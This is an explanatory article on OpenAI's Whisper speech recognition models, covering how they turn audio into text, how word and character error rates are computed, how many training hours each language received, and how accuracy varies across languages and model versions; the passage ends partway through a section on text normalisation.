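# Whisper's language coverage and how it fails on languages it was not trained to transcribe

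## How does Whisper turn speech into text, and how are its errors counted?

Whisper is a family of automatic speech recognition models, which are neural networks that turn recorded speech into written text. OpenAI released the first versions in September 2022 and has since added three more. Anyone can download and run them under an open licence, but OpenAI has not published the training code or the training data (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). The models are still in heavy use. OpenAI's *Whisper* page for the newest version on Hugging Face, a site that hosts machine learning models, shows 7.8 million downloads in a month.

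Whisper models transcribe speech in the language spoken and translate speech from other languages into English text. OpenAI lists about a hundred languages, but in the model card (information sheet) for *whisper tiny*, the smallest version, the company claims strong recognition results in only about ten.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Whisper models and described their training. The team collected 680,000 hours of audio with accompanying text from the internet, most of it English, and trained the network to predict the text from the sound. Researchers call this weak supervision, because nobody checks each transcript by hand and many contain mistakes. When speech in another language came with English text, the team kept the pair as a translation example.

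### From sound to text

Whisper accepts exactly 30 seconds of audio at a time, so the software around the model pads shorter recordings with silence. If a Hindi speaker reads a sentence in eight seconds, the software converts the recording to 16,000 measurements per second, then adds 22 seconds of silence. Most audio models also receive a mask that marks the filler. Whisper does not, so it has to infer from the signal which parts to ignore, as Hugging Face's *Fine-Tune Whisper For Multilingual ASR with 🤗 Transformers* (2022) explains.

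The software then turns the sound wave into a log-Mel spectrogram. This is a grid of time against frequency, in which each cell holds the logarithm of the sound's intensity in one frequency band at one moment. The bands follow the Mel scale, which approximates human hearing. Each column covers a 25-millisecond window, and a new window starts every 10 milliseconds, so 30 seconds of audio give 3,000 columns. With 80 frequency bands, the clip becomes a table of 240,000 numbers, computed the same way for every language.

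The spectrogram goes into the encoder, the first half of the network. It first passes through two convolution layers, which slide small filters along the time axis to pick up short acoustic patterns. Each filter in the first layer spans three columns, or about 40 milliseconds of sound by Jurafsky and Martin's count, which is long enough to register the closure of a "p" or a "t". The second layer moves two columns at a time, which halves the sequence from 3,000 positions to 1,500. The sequence then passes through a stack of Transformer blocks, which use a mechanism called attention to let each position draw on information from every other position. The encoder outputs 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds, and each reflects both the sound at that moment and its context in the clip.

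The decoder, the second half of the network, writes text in units called tokens. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single byte. Computers store text as bytes, and in the usual encoding a Latin letter without accents takes one byte and a letter of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes three. A byte-level tokeniser starts with the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges the sequences that occur most often in sample text, until the vocabulary reaches a fixed size. Frequent words become single tokens, while rare words and text in rarely sampled scripts stay split into several. Because all text consists of bytes, the decoder can in principle write any script, but some scripts need many more tokens than others. Radford and colleagues used the tokeniser of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, for the English-only versions of Whisper. For the multilingual versions they refitted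 the vocabulary at the same size, because the original would have split other languages into too many tokens.

The decoder writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the audio and all the tokens so far. If $x$ stands for the audio and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ for the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output is the product of these steps:

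$$P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{m} P(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\,x)$$

The simplest way to use these probabilities is to append the most likely token to the text and repeat until the most likely token is the end-of-transcript marker. Beam search, a more thorough method, keeps several candidate texts as it goes and picks the best one at the end.

At each step of this formula, the decoder predicts the next token from the sound $x$ and the text so far. With the text alone, it would be an ordinary language model, a network that predicts the next word from the previous ones, so Radford and colleagues call it an "audio-conditional language model". If a cough covers the word after "the cat sat on the", the text still makes "mat" a likely continuation. But relying on earlier text can also spread errors. During training, the earlier tokens come from the real transcript, a method called teacher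 forcing in a University of Toronto lecture on speech recognition. In use, they are the decoder's own output, so the predictions after a wrong token are based partly on that error.

For recordings longer than 30 seconds, the software transcribes one window, then starts the next at the model's last timestamp. Radford and colleagues found that this works reliably only with safeguards against bad windows. If a window's output is too repetitive or the model assigned it too low a probability, the software decodes the window again at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. In the example settings on OpenAI's *Whisper* page for the large-v3 version, the temperature rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and the threshold for the average log probability is −1, or about 37% per token.

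### The opening tokens

The first tokens in the decoder's sequence are instructions. The first marks the start of the transcript, and the second, the language token, stands for one language. The third selects the task, either transcription or translation into English. A fourth turns off timestamps; without it, the model adds the start and end time of each phrase, to the nearest 20 milliseconds. For the Hindi clip, the sequence is start, Hindi, transcribe, no timestamps, followed by the sentence in Devanagari. The software can also place the transcript of the previous window before these tokens as context. A separate "no speech" token marks audio without speech.

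Changing only the task token can change the language of the output. In an example on OpenAI's card for the tiny model, the "transcribe" token produces "Un vrai travail intéressant va enfin être mené sur ce sujet" from a French clip. The "translate" token produces "A very interesting work, we will finally be given on this subject", a clumsy but recognisable translation.

A user who knows the language can set the language token; otherwise, the model predicts it. The original models assign a probability to each of their 99 language tokens, and the software selects the most probable one (Peng, Yan and colleagues, 2023, *Prompting the Hidden Talent of Web-Scale Speech Models for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*). None of the 99 means "some other language", so speech in an unlisted language still receives the token of a listed one, and a user who wants to correct it has no correct token to choose.

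A wrong language token causes many more errors, even in languages that Whisper handles well. Peng and colleagues ran the large model on ASCEND, a collection of conversations that mix Mandarin and English. On the purely English utterances, the model made 31.5 errors per hundred words with the English token and 93.1 with the Mandarin token. They also tested it on SEAME, a second collection, with speakers from Singapore and Malaysia. There it made 33.8 errors per hundred words on English utterances when they set the English token by hand, and 85.5 when they let the model choose between the two languages, because it often mistook the accented English for Mandarin.

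In the faulty transcripts, the researchers often found that the model had translated part of an utterance that mixed the two languages, writing all of it in one. They then induced translation deliberately by giving the model English speech, the Russian token and the instruction to transcribe. It produced Russian text, although OpenAI had trained Whisper to translate only into English. The language token therefore both labels the input and influences which language the decoder writes.

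### The versions

OpenAI first released Whisper in five sizes, which differ in their number of layers and parameters (the values learned during training). The four smaller sizes also have English-only versions.

| Version | Released | Parameters | Encoder / decoder layers | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | September 2022 | 39 million | 4 / 4 | |
| base | September 2022 | 74 million | 6 / 6 | |
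| small | September 2022 | 244 million | 12 / 12 | |
| medium | September 2022 | 769 million | 24 / 24 | |
| large | September 2022 | 1,550 million | 32 / 32 | |
| large-v2 | by December 2022 | 1,550 million | 32 / 32 | 2.5 times as many passes over the training data |
| large-v3 | November 2023 | 1,550 million | 32 / 32 | 128 Mel bands instead of 80; new token for Cantonese; much more training data |
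| large-v3-turbo | September 2024 | 809 million | 32 / 4 | 4 decoder layers instead of 32 |

Simon Willison's *Whisper large-v3-turbo model* gives the date of large-v3, and the European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue that records how open each model is, gives the date of turbo. Turbo is large-v3 with most of the decoder removed and some further training to make up for the loss. It runs about eight times as fast as the large model on English speech. The further training used transcription data but no translation data, and according to Wolfram's *Whisper-V1 Multilingual Turbo* page, the model lost some accuracy in languages such as Thai and Cantonese. Turbo is the default in OpenAI's *Whisper* code repository, where OpenAI recommends the default setting for English. Someone who runs the software on another language without changing any settings therefore uses turbo, and the model predicts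 the language token.

Studies of Whisper either run a model zero-shot or fine-tune it. Zero-shot use means running a model as released, without further training on the language or test set in question. The original training may still have included that language, so a zero-shot test on Spanish uses a model already trained on thousands of hours of Spanish. Fine-tuning means training a released model further on new pairs of audio and text, by the same method as the original training but on far less data. Hugging Face's guide, for example, fine-tunes the small model on about eight hours of Hindi.

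OpenAI designed Whisper for zero-shot use, and this approach worked well in English. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper large-v2 with an earlier model, wav2vec 2.0, in a version trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks. Both models got 2.7% of words wrong on LibriSpeech's easier test recordings. On thirteen other English test sets, the average error rate was 12.8% for Whisper and 29.3% for wav2vec 2.0.

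### Word and character error rates

Those percentages are word error rates (WER), the standard measure in the field. To compute one, a program aligns the model's output with a correct transcript, the reference, in the way that needs the fewest corrections. It then counts substituted words ($S$), deleted words ($D$) and inserted words ($I$), and divides by the number of words in the reference ($N$):

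$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Hugging Face's *Evaluation metrics for ASR*, a chapter of an online course, gives an example in which the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the output is "the cat sit on the". One word is wrong and one is missing, which makes two errors against six reference words, so the WER is 2/6, or 33.3%. Some papers write this as 0.333, with 1.0 meaning 100%. Human transcripts also contain errors. The *ASR Metrics* page from NIST, the US standards institute, puts the WER of human-made closed captions at 10.3% in one collection of broadcast news that the institute used.

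Despite its name, the rate has no upper limit of 100%. Suppose the reference has four words and the model writes ten, all unrelated to it. The alignment pairs four of the ten with the four correct words and counts them as substitutions. The other six are insertions:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{4+0+6}{4}=2.5=250\%$$

A model that wrote nothing for this clip would have four deletions and a WER of 100%, so by this measure any result above 100% is worse than an empty transcript. Every reference word is either correct, substituted or deleted, so the WER passes 100% exactly when there are more inserted words than correct ones.

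Evaluators usually add up the errors over a whole test set and divide by the total number of words in the reference transcripts, so a few very long, wrong outputs can raise the WER a lot. For example, a model that makes one error in each of 100 ten-word sentences has a WER of 10%. If it instead writes 200 unrelated words for just one of those sentences, the WER rises to 29.9%.

Differences in spelling and punctuation can also count as errors, so evaluators normally first run both texts through a normaliser, a program that removes differences of style such as capital letters and commas. Radford and colleagues wrote their own, which cut the WER by up to half on some test sets, often because of a trivial quirk in the reference transcripts, such as a space inside contractions. Hugging Face's course tests Whisper on Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, which is not on Whisper's list. Before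 fine-tuning, the model's WER was 168% on the raw text and 126% after normalisation.

The character error rate (CER) uses the same formula with characters in place of words. In the cat example, one letter is wrong and four characters are missing, counting the space before "mat". The reference has 22 characters, so the CER is 5/22, or 22.7%, while the WER is 33.3%. The CER is more suitable for languages such as Chinese, which is written without spaces between words. Small spelling mistakes raise the CER less than the WER, but it too can exceed 100% when there are many insertions, as Hugging Face notes in its definition of the metric. An output without a single correct word can still have a CER well below 100%, because unrelated sentences in the same alphabet share some letters by chance. CER and WER values are therefore not directly comparable.

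Most of the multilingual figures for Whisper come from two test sets, FLEURS and Common Voice. FLEURS (Conneau, Ma and colleagues, 2022) contains recordings of native speakers of 102 languages reading translations of the same English Wikipedia sentences, with about 12 hours of speech per language. In Mozilla's Common Voice, volunteers read sentences aloud and other volunteers check the recordings. It contained 33,150 hours of speech in 133 languages as of Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 draft. Both test sets consist of read speech, which is easier to recognise than conversation. In English, good systems get about 2% of words wrong on audiobooks and as many as 25.5% on recordings of dinner parties.

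FLEURS can also be used to test how well Whisper chooses the language token, which the rest of the transcript depends on. Radford and colleagues found that their best model identified the language correctly 80.3% of the time across the 82 FLEURS languages in its training data. The training data contained no audio in the other 20 languages.

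## Which languages was Whisper trained on, and for how many hours?

OpenAI trained the first Whisper models on 681,070 hours of audio, 64% of which was English speech with English transcripts. The rest covered 98 other languages unevenly. Chinese has 23,446 hours of speech with Chinese transcripts, Lao has about six minutes, and 24 languages have none. These figures come from a chart in the appendix of the 2022 paper by Radford and colleagues. OpenAI has not published the data. *Dolphin* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a rival model for 40 languages of Asia and the Middle East, points out that OpenAI has not disclosed how it selected the data either.

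### How OpenAI assembled the data

The team left the web transcripts mostly unchanged, including their punctuation and capital letters. It split each recording into 30-second segments, each paired with the matching part of the transcript, and kept some segments without speech so that the model could learn to recognise them.

Many transcripts on the internet come from older speech recognition programs. Research on translation had shown that training on a mix of human and machine text can harm a model, so Radford and colleagues wrote rules to find and remove machine transcripts. Older programs often leave out commas, exclamation marks and paragraph breaks, and people rarely write a transcript entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case, so the rules used these features as clues. Hindi, Thai and Arabic have no capital letters, so the rules may have missed more machine transcripts in those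 languages, but Radford and colleagues do not report how well the rules worked in each language.

One program then identified the language of the speech in each pair, and another, CLD2, identified the language of the text. The team had trained the first program on VoxLingua107, a collection of recordings in 107 languages. A Hindi recording with Hindi text became a transcription example, and one with English text became a translation example. If the text was in any other language, such as Tamil, the team left the pair out.

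This rule kept out many mismatched transcripts, but it could also remove good ones. For example, spoken Hindi and Urdu are very similar, so the audio program could label a Hindi recording as Urdu. The rule would then remove the recording and its correct Hindi transcript because the two languages didn't match. If the same recording had English text instead, it would stay in the data, wrongly labelled as a translation from Urdu. The language of the text was therefore a second check on the language of the audio for transcription examples, but not for translation examples.

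The team also removed near-duplicate transcripts. After training a first model, it measured the model's error rate on each data source and inspected sources by hand, prioritizing large ones with high error rates. It found transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the speech, and machine captions that the rules had missed. Small sources, which probably include most of those in rarer languages, therefore received less scrutiny.

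### Hours per language

After this filtering, the team had 438,218 hours of English transcription, 117,113 hours of transcription in other languages and 125,739 hours of translation into English. OpenAI's announcement of Whisper described about a third of the audio as non-English. More than half of that third was paired with English text, so it trained the model to translate speech into English rather than transcribe it in the original language. Speech in other languages paired with text in the same language makes up only 17% of the whole dataset.

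| Language | Transcription hours | Translation hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 23,446 | 11,731 |
| German | 13,344 | 4,309 |
| Spanish | 11,100 | 6,693 |
| Russian | 9,761 | 7,687 |
| Korean | 7,993 | 19,938 |
| Japanese | 7,054 | 8,860 |
| Indonesian | 1,014 | 1,174 |
| Arabic | 739 | 2,286 |
| Thai | 226 | 1,635 |
| Welsh | 73 | 8,263 |
| Hindi | 12 | 5,438 |
| Swahili | 5.4 | 282 |
| Bengali | 1.3 | 1,988 |
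| Malayalam | 0.5 | 892 |
| Lao | 0.1 | 20 |

Ten languages make up 85% of the transcription hours outside English: Chinese, German, Spanish, Russian, French, Portuguese, Korean, Japanese, Turkish and Polish. Forty-four languages have fewer than 100 hours each and together account for less than 1% of the total. Thirteen of these have less than one hour each and about five hours combined. Lao has six minutes, or a dozen 30-second segments, and the original training runs used each segment only two or three times.

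A language can also have plenty of translation data but very little transcription data. Hindi has about 450 times as many hours of speech paired with English text as with Hindi text.

A language's transcription hours are not proportional to its number of speakers. Finnish, with about five million native speakers, has 1,066 hours, while Bengali, with more than 200 million, has 1.3. The hours also don't reflect how much transcribed speech exists. Meng and colleagues combined commercial and public collections to train their Dolphin model and obtained more than 100 hours in each of 36 Eastern languages. Whisper's published data has at least 100 hours in only 30 languages worldwide, besides English. The number of transcription hours for a language largely predicts how accurately Whisper transcribes it.

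### The 24 token-only languages

Radford and colleagues put the number of languages with transcription data at 75, which matches their chart: English and 74 others. The chart's translation half contains 98 languages, which is every language with a token except English. Subtracting 75 from the 99 language tokens leaves 24 languages that appear only in the translation data. These are the token-only languages:

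| Translation hours | Token-only languages |
|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | Norwegian Nynorsk (1,889), Latin (1,614), Māori (1,381) |
| 100 to 999 | Javanese (622), Yoruba (432), Hawaiian (338), Shona (279), Breton (269), Sanskrit (195), Tibetan (186), Assamese (136) |
| 10 to 99 | Mongolian (79), Pashto (63), Occitan (49), Faroese (46), Sindhi (46), Amharic (32), Somali (21), Lingala (20), Tatar (14), Luxembourgish (10) |
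| Under 10 | Hausa (8), Bashkir (1), Turkmen (1) |

In the training examples for these languages, the "translate" token always followed the language token. No example began with "Amharic, transcribe", but a user can select that combination as easily as "French, transcribe".

Radford and colleagues do not explain why these languages have no transcription data. They may have found no recordings with transcripts in the same language, or one of the two detection programs may have failed to recognise the language, so the recordings and transcripts never matched. Nynorsk is a special case because it is one of the two written standards of Norwegian, not a separate spoken language. Norwegian has its own token and 266 transcription hours.

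The published data therefore divides the world's languages into three groups:

| Group | Languages | Language token | Transcription hours | Translation hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription-trained | 75 | Yes | 0.1 to 438,218 | 2 to 19,938 (none for English) |
| Token-only | 24 | Yes | None | 1 to 1,889 |
| Unlisted | Several thousand | No | None | None under their own name |

Unlisted languages include Zulu, Igbo, Irish and Kyrgyz. Some speech in these languages may still have entered the training data under a wrong label, if the program that identified languages from audio misclassified it. The FLEURS test set includes 68 transcription-trained languages, 14 token-only languages and 20 unlisted ones. Ten token-only languages, among them Tibetan, Tatar and Hawaiian, are not in FLEURS, so the most widely used multilingual results for Whisper don't cover them.

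Other counts of Whisper's languages also circulate. Radford and colleagues write in their introduction that 117,000 hours "cover 96 other languages". But those are only the transcription hours, which their chart divides among 74 languages, and the non-English data as a whole covers 98. Hugging Face's *Model Card*, a copy of OpenAI's information sheet, also gives 98. The count of 96 seems to date back to the release. In October 2022, InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases 1.6 Billion Parameter Multilingual Speech Recognition AI Whisper* gave a total of 97 languages, presumably the 96 plus English. Neither the paper nor the model card explains the difference between 96 and 98.

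### English speech labelled as Welsh

Welsh has 8,263 hours of translation data in the paper's chart and about 9,000 in its text. Only Korean, Chinese and Japanese have more, although Welsh has fewer than a million speakers. Radford and colleagues inspected the data and found that most of it was English speech with English captions. The audio program had misclassified the speech as Welsh, so the matching rule labeled each pair as translation instead of English transcription.

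Whisper translates from Welsh much worse than its hours of Welsh translation data would suggest. On FLEURS, large-v2's translations from Welsh score 13 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Its translations from French score 32, though it was trained on about half as many hours of French translation data.

The 73 hours of Welsh transcription data are probably more reliable, because an English recording that the audio program mistook for Welsh could count as Welsh transcription only if the text program also identified its transcript as Welsh.

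Radford and colleagues describe this inspection only for Welsh, but they suspect that errors in language detection made the translation data noisier in general. Some of the token-only figures look doubtful for the same reason. Latin has more translation hours than Swedish (1,055), and Māori has more than Indonesian (1,174). Whisper may have been trained on much less Latin and Māori than the chart suggests.

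### The training data of large-v3

OpenAI trained large-v3 on about 5 million hours of audio, seven times as much as it used for the original models. One million hours were weakly labelled, and the other 4 million were pseudo-labelled, meaning that large-v2 produced the transcripts. OpenAI's page for the model does not list the hours for any language, including English, or describe how the company chose the audio or checked the pseudo-labels. Meng and colleagues, who compared the training of several models, listed large-v3's batch size, learning rate and optimiser as "unknown".

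The hours in the tables above therefore apply only to the versions up to large-v2. For large-v3 and turbo, which is derived from large-v3, the published information does not show whether human transcripts were added for any of the 24 token-only languages. The pseudo-labels are unlikely to have made up for missing human transcripts, because large-v2, which produced them, had no transcription data in those languages. Its transcripts of Amharic speech, for example, would be poor training data.

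In 2022 the team tried to remove machine transcripts from the training data, but such transcripts make up four fifths of the data used to train large-v3. This may do little harm in languages that large-v2 transcribes well, because its output includes the punctuation and capital letters that older programs left out. In languages that large-v2 transcribes badly, large-v3 could learn large-v2's mistakes.

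The new Cantonese token brings the total to 100, but OpenAI does not state how many hours of Cantonese it used.

### What OpenAI means by "supported"

OpenAI also offers Whisper through a paid API, under the name whisper-1. An older version of the API's guide, *Speech to text*, lists 57 supported languages. OpenAI included a language only if the model's WER for it was below 50%. It said the model would also return results for other languages, but that their quality would be low.

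The guide does not name the test set behind this cutoff, but the 57 languages are exactly those for which large-v2 has a WER below 50% on FLEURS, according to the appendix of Radford et al. Languages were therefore listed based on test results, not training hours. Māori, a token-only language, qualified with a WER of 38.5%. Nineteen languages with transcription hours are missing from the list. Twelve of them, including Bengali and Telugu, had error rates above the cutoff, and the other seven, including Basque and Albanian, are not in FLEURS.

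The model may make many mistakes even in a listed language. Nepali qualified with a WER of 47.1%, or nearly one error for every two words.

OpenAI has dropped the cutoff from the current version of the guide. It now writes that "Whisper supports 98 languages, but accuracy varies by language" and refers readers to the full language list. OpenAI thus counts a language as supported if Whisper has a token for it, even if the published training data does not contain a single hour of transcription for that language. The figure of 98 seems to leave out English, since it matches the original number of non-English languages.

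On 26 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it will shut down the whisper-1 service on 26 February 2027, and it recommends the newer models gpt-transcribe and gpt-live-transcribe as replacements. When gpt-transcribe cannot identify the language reliably, it returns an empty list of languages, whereas Whisper's language detection always selects one of its language tokens.

The shutdown does not affect the downloadable models. In their code repository, OpenAI warns that performance "varies widely depending on the language". For the list of available languages, it refers users to the file that defines the tokens, so "available" there means the same as "supported" in the current guide.

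## How does accuracy vary across languages, and how far can the figures be trusted?

On FLEURS, the WER of Whisper large-v2 ranges from 3.0% in Spanish to 156.5% in Sindhi, a token-only language. Among the languages with transcription hours, the number of hours accounts for most of the variation in WER. Radford and colleagues found a squared correlation of 0.83 between the logarithms of WER and hours. In their fitted trend, WER halves for every 16-fold increase in hours.

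### The fourth-root rule

A straight line between two logarithms corresponds to a power law. If $h$ is the number of transcription hours and $C$ is a constant, then

$$\text{WER}=C\,h^{-\beta}$$

Multiplying $h$ by 16 halves the WER, which fixes the exponent:

$$16^{-\beta}=\tfrac{1}{2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta=\frac{\log 2}{\log 16}=\frac{1}{4}$$

The word error rate (WER) is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the hours of training audio. Doubling the hours removes about 16% of the errors, and cutting them to a tenth requires 10,000 times as many hours.

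Danish, with 473 hours and a WER of 13.8%, can serve as a starting point. Each division of the hours by 16 should double the error rate:

| Hours | WER predicted from Danish | Language with similar hours | Measured WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27.6% | Serbian (28 hours) | 33.9% |
| 1.8 | 55.2% | Belarusian (2.4 hours) | 45.4% |
| 0.12 | 110.4% | Lao (0.1 hours) | 101.5% |

All three predictions are within about a quarter of the measured error rate, although the training hours differ by a factor of 4,000. However, two of the matches are weaker than they look. Radford and colleagues inserted a space after every letter before scoring Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Lao and Burmese, which are written without spaces between words. The figure for Lao is therefore in effect a character error rate.

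Serbian's error rate is close to the prediction but much higher than those of its nearest relatives, Bosnian and Croatian. Speakers of the three languages understand each other easily, and large-v2 has a WER of 15.7% in Bosnian with only 11 hours of training data and 13.4% in Croatian with 91. One possible reason for the gap is that Serbian is written in two alphabets. If the model writes the right words in Latin letters and the reference is in Cyrillic, every word counts as an error.

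The rule also fails for languages with very little training data. FLEURS includes 13 languages with between 0.1 and 2 hours of transcribed training audio, and large-v2 has a WER of 99% or higher in eight of them. Once almost every word is wrong, the WER can rise further only if the model writes extra words, which has little to do with the exact number of hours.

The rule comes from comparing languages within one model, so it does not show how fast the WER would fall if OpenAI added hours for a single language. Radford and colleagues came closer to testing this by training medium-sized models on random subsets of the dataset. Increasing the total 16-fold, from 3,405 to 54,486 hours, cut the average WER across languages by more than half, from 92.4% to 36.4%. The next 12.5-fold increase, to the full dataset, lowered it only to 29.2%, whereas the fourth-root rule would give 19.4%. The team suggested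 that the models might need to be larger or train for longer to benefit from so much data, or that the gains from adding data might be running out, but could not tell which from its experiments.

### Languages that do not fit

Some languages are far from the prediction. The table again uses Danish as the starting point, so the predicted values are approximate.

| Language | Script | Hours | Predicted WER | Measured WER |
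|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galician | Latin | 8.9 | 37% | 15.4% |
| Marathi | Devanagari | 0.6 | 73% | 38.3% |
| Nepali | Devanagari | 0.6 | 73% | 47.1% |
| Gujarati | Gujarati | 0.3 | 87% | 102.7% |
| Punjabi | Gurmukhi | 0.8 | 68% | 102.4% |
| Bengali | Bengali | 1.3 | 60% | 104.1% |
| Kannada | Kannada | 3.8 | 46% | 37.0% |
| Telugu | Telugu | 4.3 | 45% | 99.0% |
| Greek | Greek | 529 | 13% | 12.5% |
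| Hebrew | Hebrew | 688 | 13% | 27.1% |
| Korean | Hangul | 7,993 | 7% | 14.3% |

Radford and colleagues noticed that many of the languages with unexpectedly high error rates, including Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean, have their own scripts and are only distantly related to the Indo-European languages that dominate the training data. They suggested that training on other languages may help less when none of them is closely related, that the tokeniser may suit these languages badly, or that data quality may vary. They did not test these explanations, but their FLEURS results allow some rough comparisons.

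Training data in related languages does seem to help. Galician is very close to Portuguese and Spanish, which together have almost 20,000 transcription hours, and its WER is less than half the predicted value. But some non-Indo-European languages also do well. Finnish (9.7%), Turkish (8.4%), Indonesian (7.1%) and Swahili (39.3%), all written in the Latin alphabet, have WERs close to the prediction or better.

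Script seems to matter most for languages with few hours of transcription data. Marathi, Nepali, Gujarati, Punjabi and Bengali are all related to Hindi, and each has less than two hours. Marathi and Nepali share Hindi's script, Devanagari, and do much better than predicted. The other three have their own scripts and error rates above 100%, even though Bengali has twice as many hours as Marathi. This may be because Whisper can apply what it learned about writing Hindi only to languages that use the same script.

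A separate script is less of an obstacle when a language has hundreds of hours of training data, since Greek's error rate fits the overall trend for its number of hours. Hebrew has more hours than Greek but twice the error rate. Hebrew spelling leaves out most vowels, which may make it harder to learn than Greek, but no one has isolated that effect in Whisper.

Telugu is the hardest case to explain. It belongs to the same language family as Kannada, their scripts are similar, and both use three bytes per letter. Kannada has slightly fewer hours of training audio, yet large-v2's WER is 37.0% in Kannada and 99.0% in Telugu. The original large model had a WER of 69.8% in Kannada and 100.6% in Telugu. Large-v2, which trained for longer on the same data, nearly halved the Kannada rate but barely changed the Telugu one.

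The next version, large-v3, did much better. *Whale* (Kashiwagi, Futami and colleagues, 2025), a Sony paper about a rival model, reports a WER of 38.0% for it in Telugu. Large-v3's Hugging Face page lists no change to the tokeniser apart from the Cantonese token, so the tokeniser is unlikely to have been the main obstacle. More or better training data is the likelier explanation. The original Telugu data came to only 4.3 hours, so one bad source could have spoiled much of it.

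Māori is the most surprising exception. Large-v2 has a WER of 38.5% in Māori without any transcription hours, while its WERs in the other token-only languages with published results range from 75.3% in Occitan to 156.5% in Sindhi. Māori has few sounds and regular spelling in the Latin alphabet, so a model that has learned to write other languages could probably spell many Māori words by sound. But Shona and Somali also have fairly regular spelling in Latin letters, and their WERs are above 100%. The model may also have learned from Māori words and names in English transcripts from New Zealand, or from transcribed Māori speech that was labelled as another language.

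### Smaller models lose the rarer languages first

All of these figures are for large-v2, the most accurate model in the 2022 paper. The smaller versions make more errors in nearly every major language, although in Chinese the medium model (12.1%) does better than large-v2 (14.7%). The size of the loss differs greatly between languages. These are the FLEURS results from Radford and colleagues:

| Language | Hours | tiny | base | small | medium | large-v2 |
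|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 11,100 | 15.9% | 9.9% | 5.6% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Welsh | 73 | 101.3% | 85.3% | 59.3% | 40.8% | 33.0% |
| Hindi | 12 | 102.3% | 101.1% | 38.4% | 26.8% | 21.5% |
| Swahili | 5.4 | 100.9% | 92.5% | 73.7% | 52.8% | 39.3% |
| Kannada | 3.8 | 100.7% | 107.2% | 100.4% | 77.7% | 37.0% |
| Bengali | 1.3 | 101.6% | 100.6% | 104.4% | 100.6% | 104.1% |

The tiny model can still produce a rough transcript in Spanish, but its Hindi output has a higher word error rate (WER) than a blank transcript would. Hindi output first becomes recognisable with the small model, and Kannada output only with large-v2. A developer who reads that Whisper has a WER of about 20% in Hindi and then installs one of the smaller models on a phone may get far more errors than that.

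### Translation follows the hours less closely

For translation into English, the squared correlation between performance and training hours is only 0.24. Large-v2 scores 34.1 BLEU when translating from Afrikaans, which has 330 hours of translation training data, but 21.3 from Korean, which has 19,938. It scores 1.4 from Yoruba, which has 432 hours.

Radford and colleagues suspect that part of the reason is mislabelled audio, as with Welsh. If many of the hours counted for a language are actually in another language, the total is a poor measure of its training data. Similarity to English and its relatives probably matters too, since Afrikaans, Catalan and Bosnian all score about 30 or more with fewer than 350 hours.

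The translation scores also show that the model can understand some speech in a language even when its WER is around 100%. In Malayalam, large-v2 has a WER of 100.7% but translates into English with a BLEU score of 16.7, higher than its score from Welsh. Gujarati (102.7% and 16.2) and Bengali (104.1% and 13.2) are similar. Each of these languages has between 208 and 1,988 hours of translation training data but at most 1.3 hours for transcription. The model has evidently learned to recognise some speech in these languages without learning to write it in their own scripts.

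### Results for large-v3 and turbo

OpenAI says that large-v3 makes 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 across a wide variety of languages, but the gains are uneven. Kashiwagi and colleagues report that large-v3's error rate on FLEURS is 8.2% in Romanian, down from 14.4% for large-v2 in the 2022 paper, and 34.5% in Swahili, down from 39.3%. The rate in Korean hardly changed, and in Pashto, a token-only language, it is still 89.0%.

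Small differences between the two papers' error rates mean little. For Thai, Radford and colleagues' 11.5% is a character error rate, while Kashiwagi and colleagues' 30.0% is a word error rate, so the two figures can't be compared directly. German and Ukrainian also look slightly worse in the newer results, possibly because of different decoding settings.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) avoided this problem by running several versions under the same conditions. It measured the character error rate (CER) on 20 FLEURS clips in each of 58 languages. The models were not given the language token and had to predict it.

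| Version | Median CER across languages | Mean CER across languages |
|---|---|---|
| large-v2 | 9.7% | 42.2% |
| large-v3 | 7.5% | 30.5% |
| large-v3-turbo | 7.8% | 51.1% |

With large-v3, half of the 58 languages have a CER at or below the median of 7.5% (0.075 in the paper's notation). The CER is below 15% in 35 of the languages and about 1% in Spanish, Italian and Dutch. The mean is four times the median because the model does extremely badly in a few languages: the CER is 181% in Amharic, 158% in Khmer and 144% in Somali. Those three languages account for more than a quarter of the sum used to calculate the mean. The median is the better guide to how Whisper performs in a typical FLEURS language, but it doesn't show how badly the model does in the languages where it fails.

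With only 20 clips per language, a single clip can also change a language's result a lot. If the clips are equally long and the model's output for one of them is 20 times as long as the correct transcript, that clip alone adds about 95 percentage points to the language's CER. The ranking of the worst languages is therefore uncertain, but their error rates are so high that testing more clips would be very unlikely to produce good results.

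Turbo's median error rate is close to large-v3's, but its mean is much higher. Zolkepli attributes the gap to repetition loops, which occurred in 4.7% of turbo's clips and 0.9% of large-v3's. The test ran without temperature fallback, which decodes a window again when its text is too repetitive. With OpenAI's usual settings, turbo would probably loop less often.

OpenAI's description of turbo is more favourable. The model card, OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, mentions only "a minor quality degradation" compared with large-v3. OpenAI's *turbo model release* note describes turbo as about as accurate as large-v2, except in some languages such as Thai and Cantonese. However, the note's chart includes only languages in which large-v3 had an error rate of 20% or less, so it cannot show whether removing most of the decoder did more harm in languages where large-v3 was already weak.

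### How the normaliser hides errors

Most of these WER figures depend on Whisper's normaliser, a program with detailed rules for English. For all other languages, Radford and colleagues used a few basic rules because they lacked the linguistic knowledge to write a normaliser for each one. These rules delete text in brackets, change capitals to lower case, and replace every punctuation mark, symbol and combining mark with a space.

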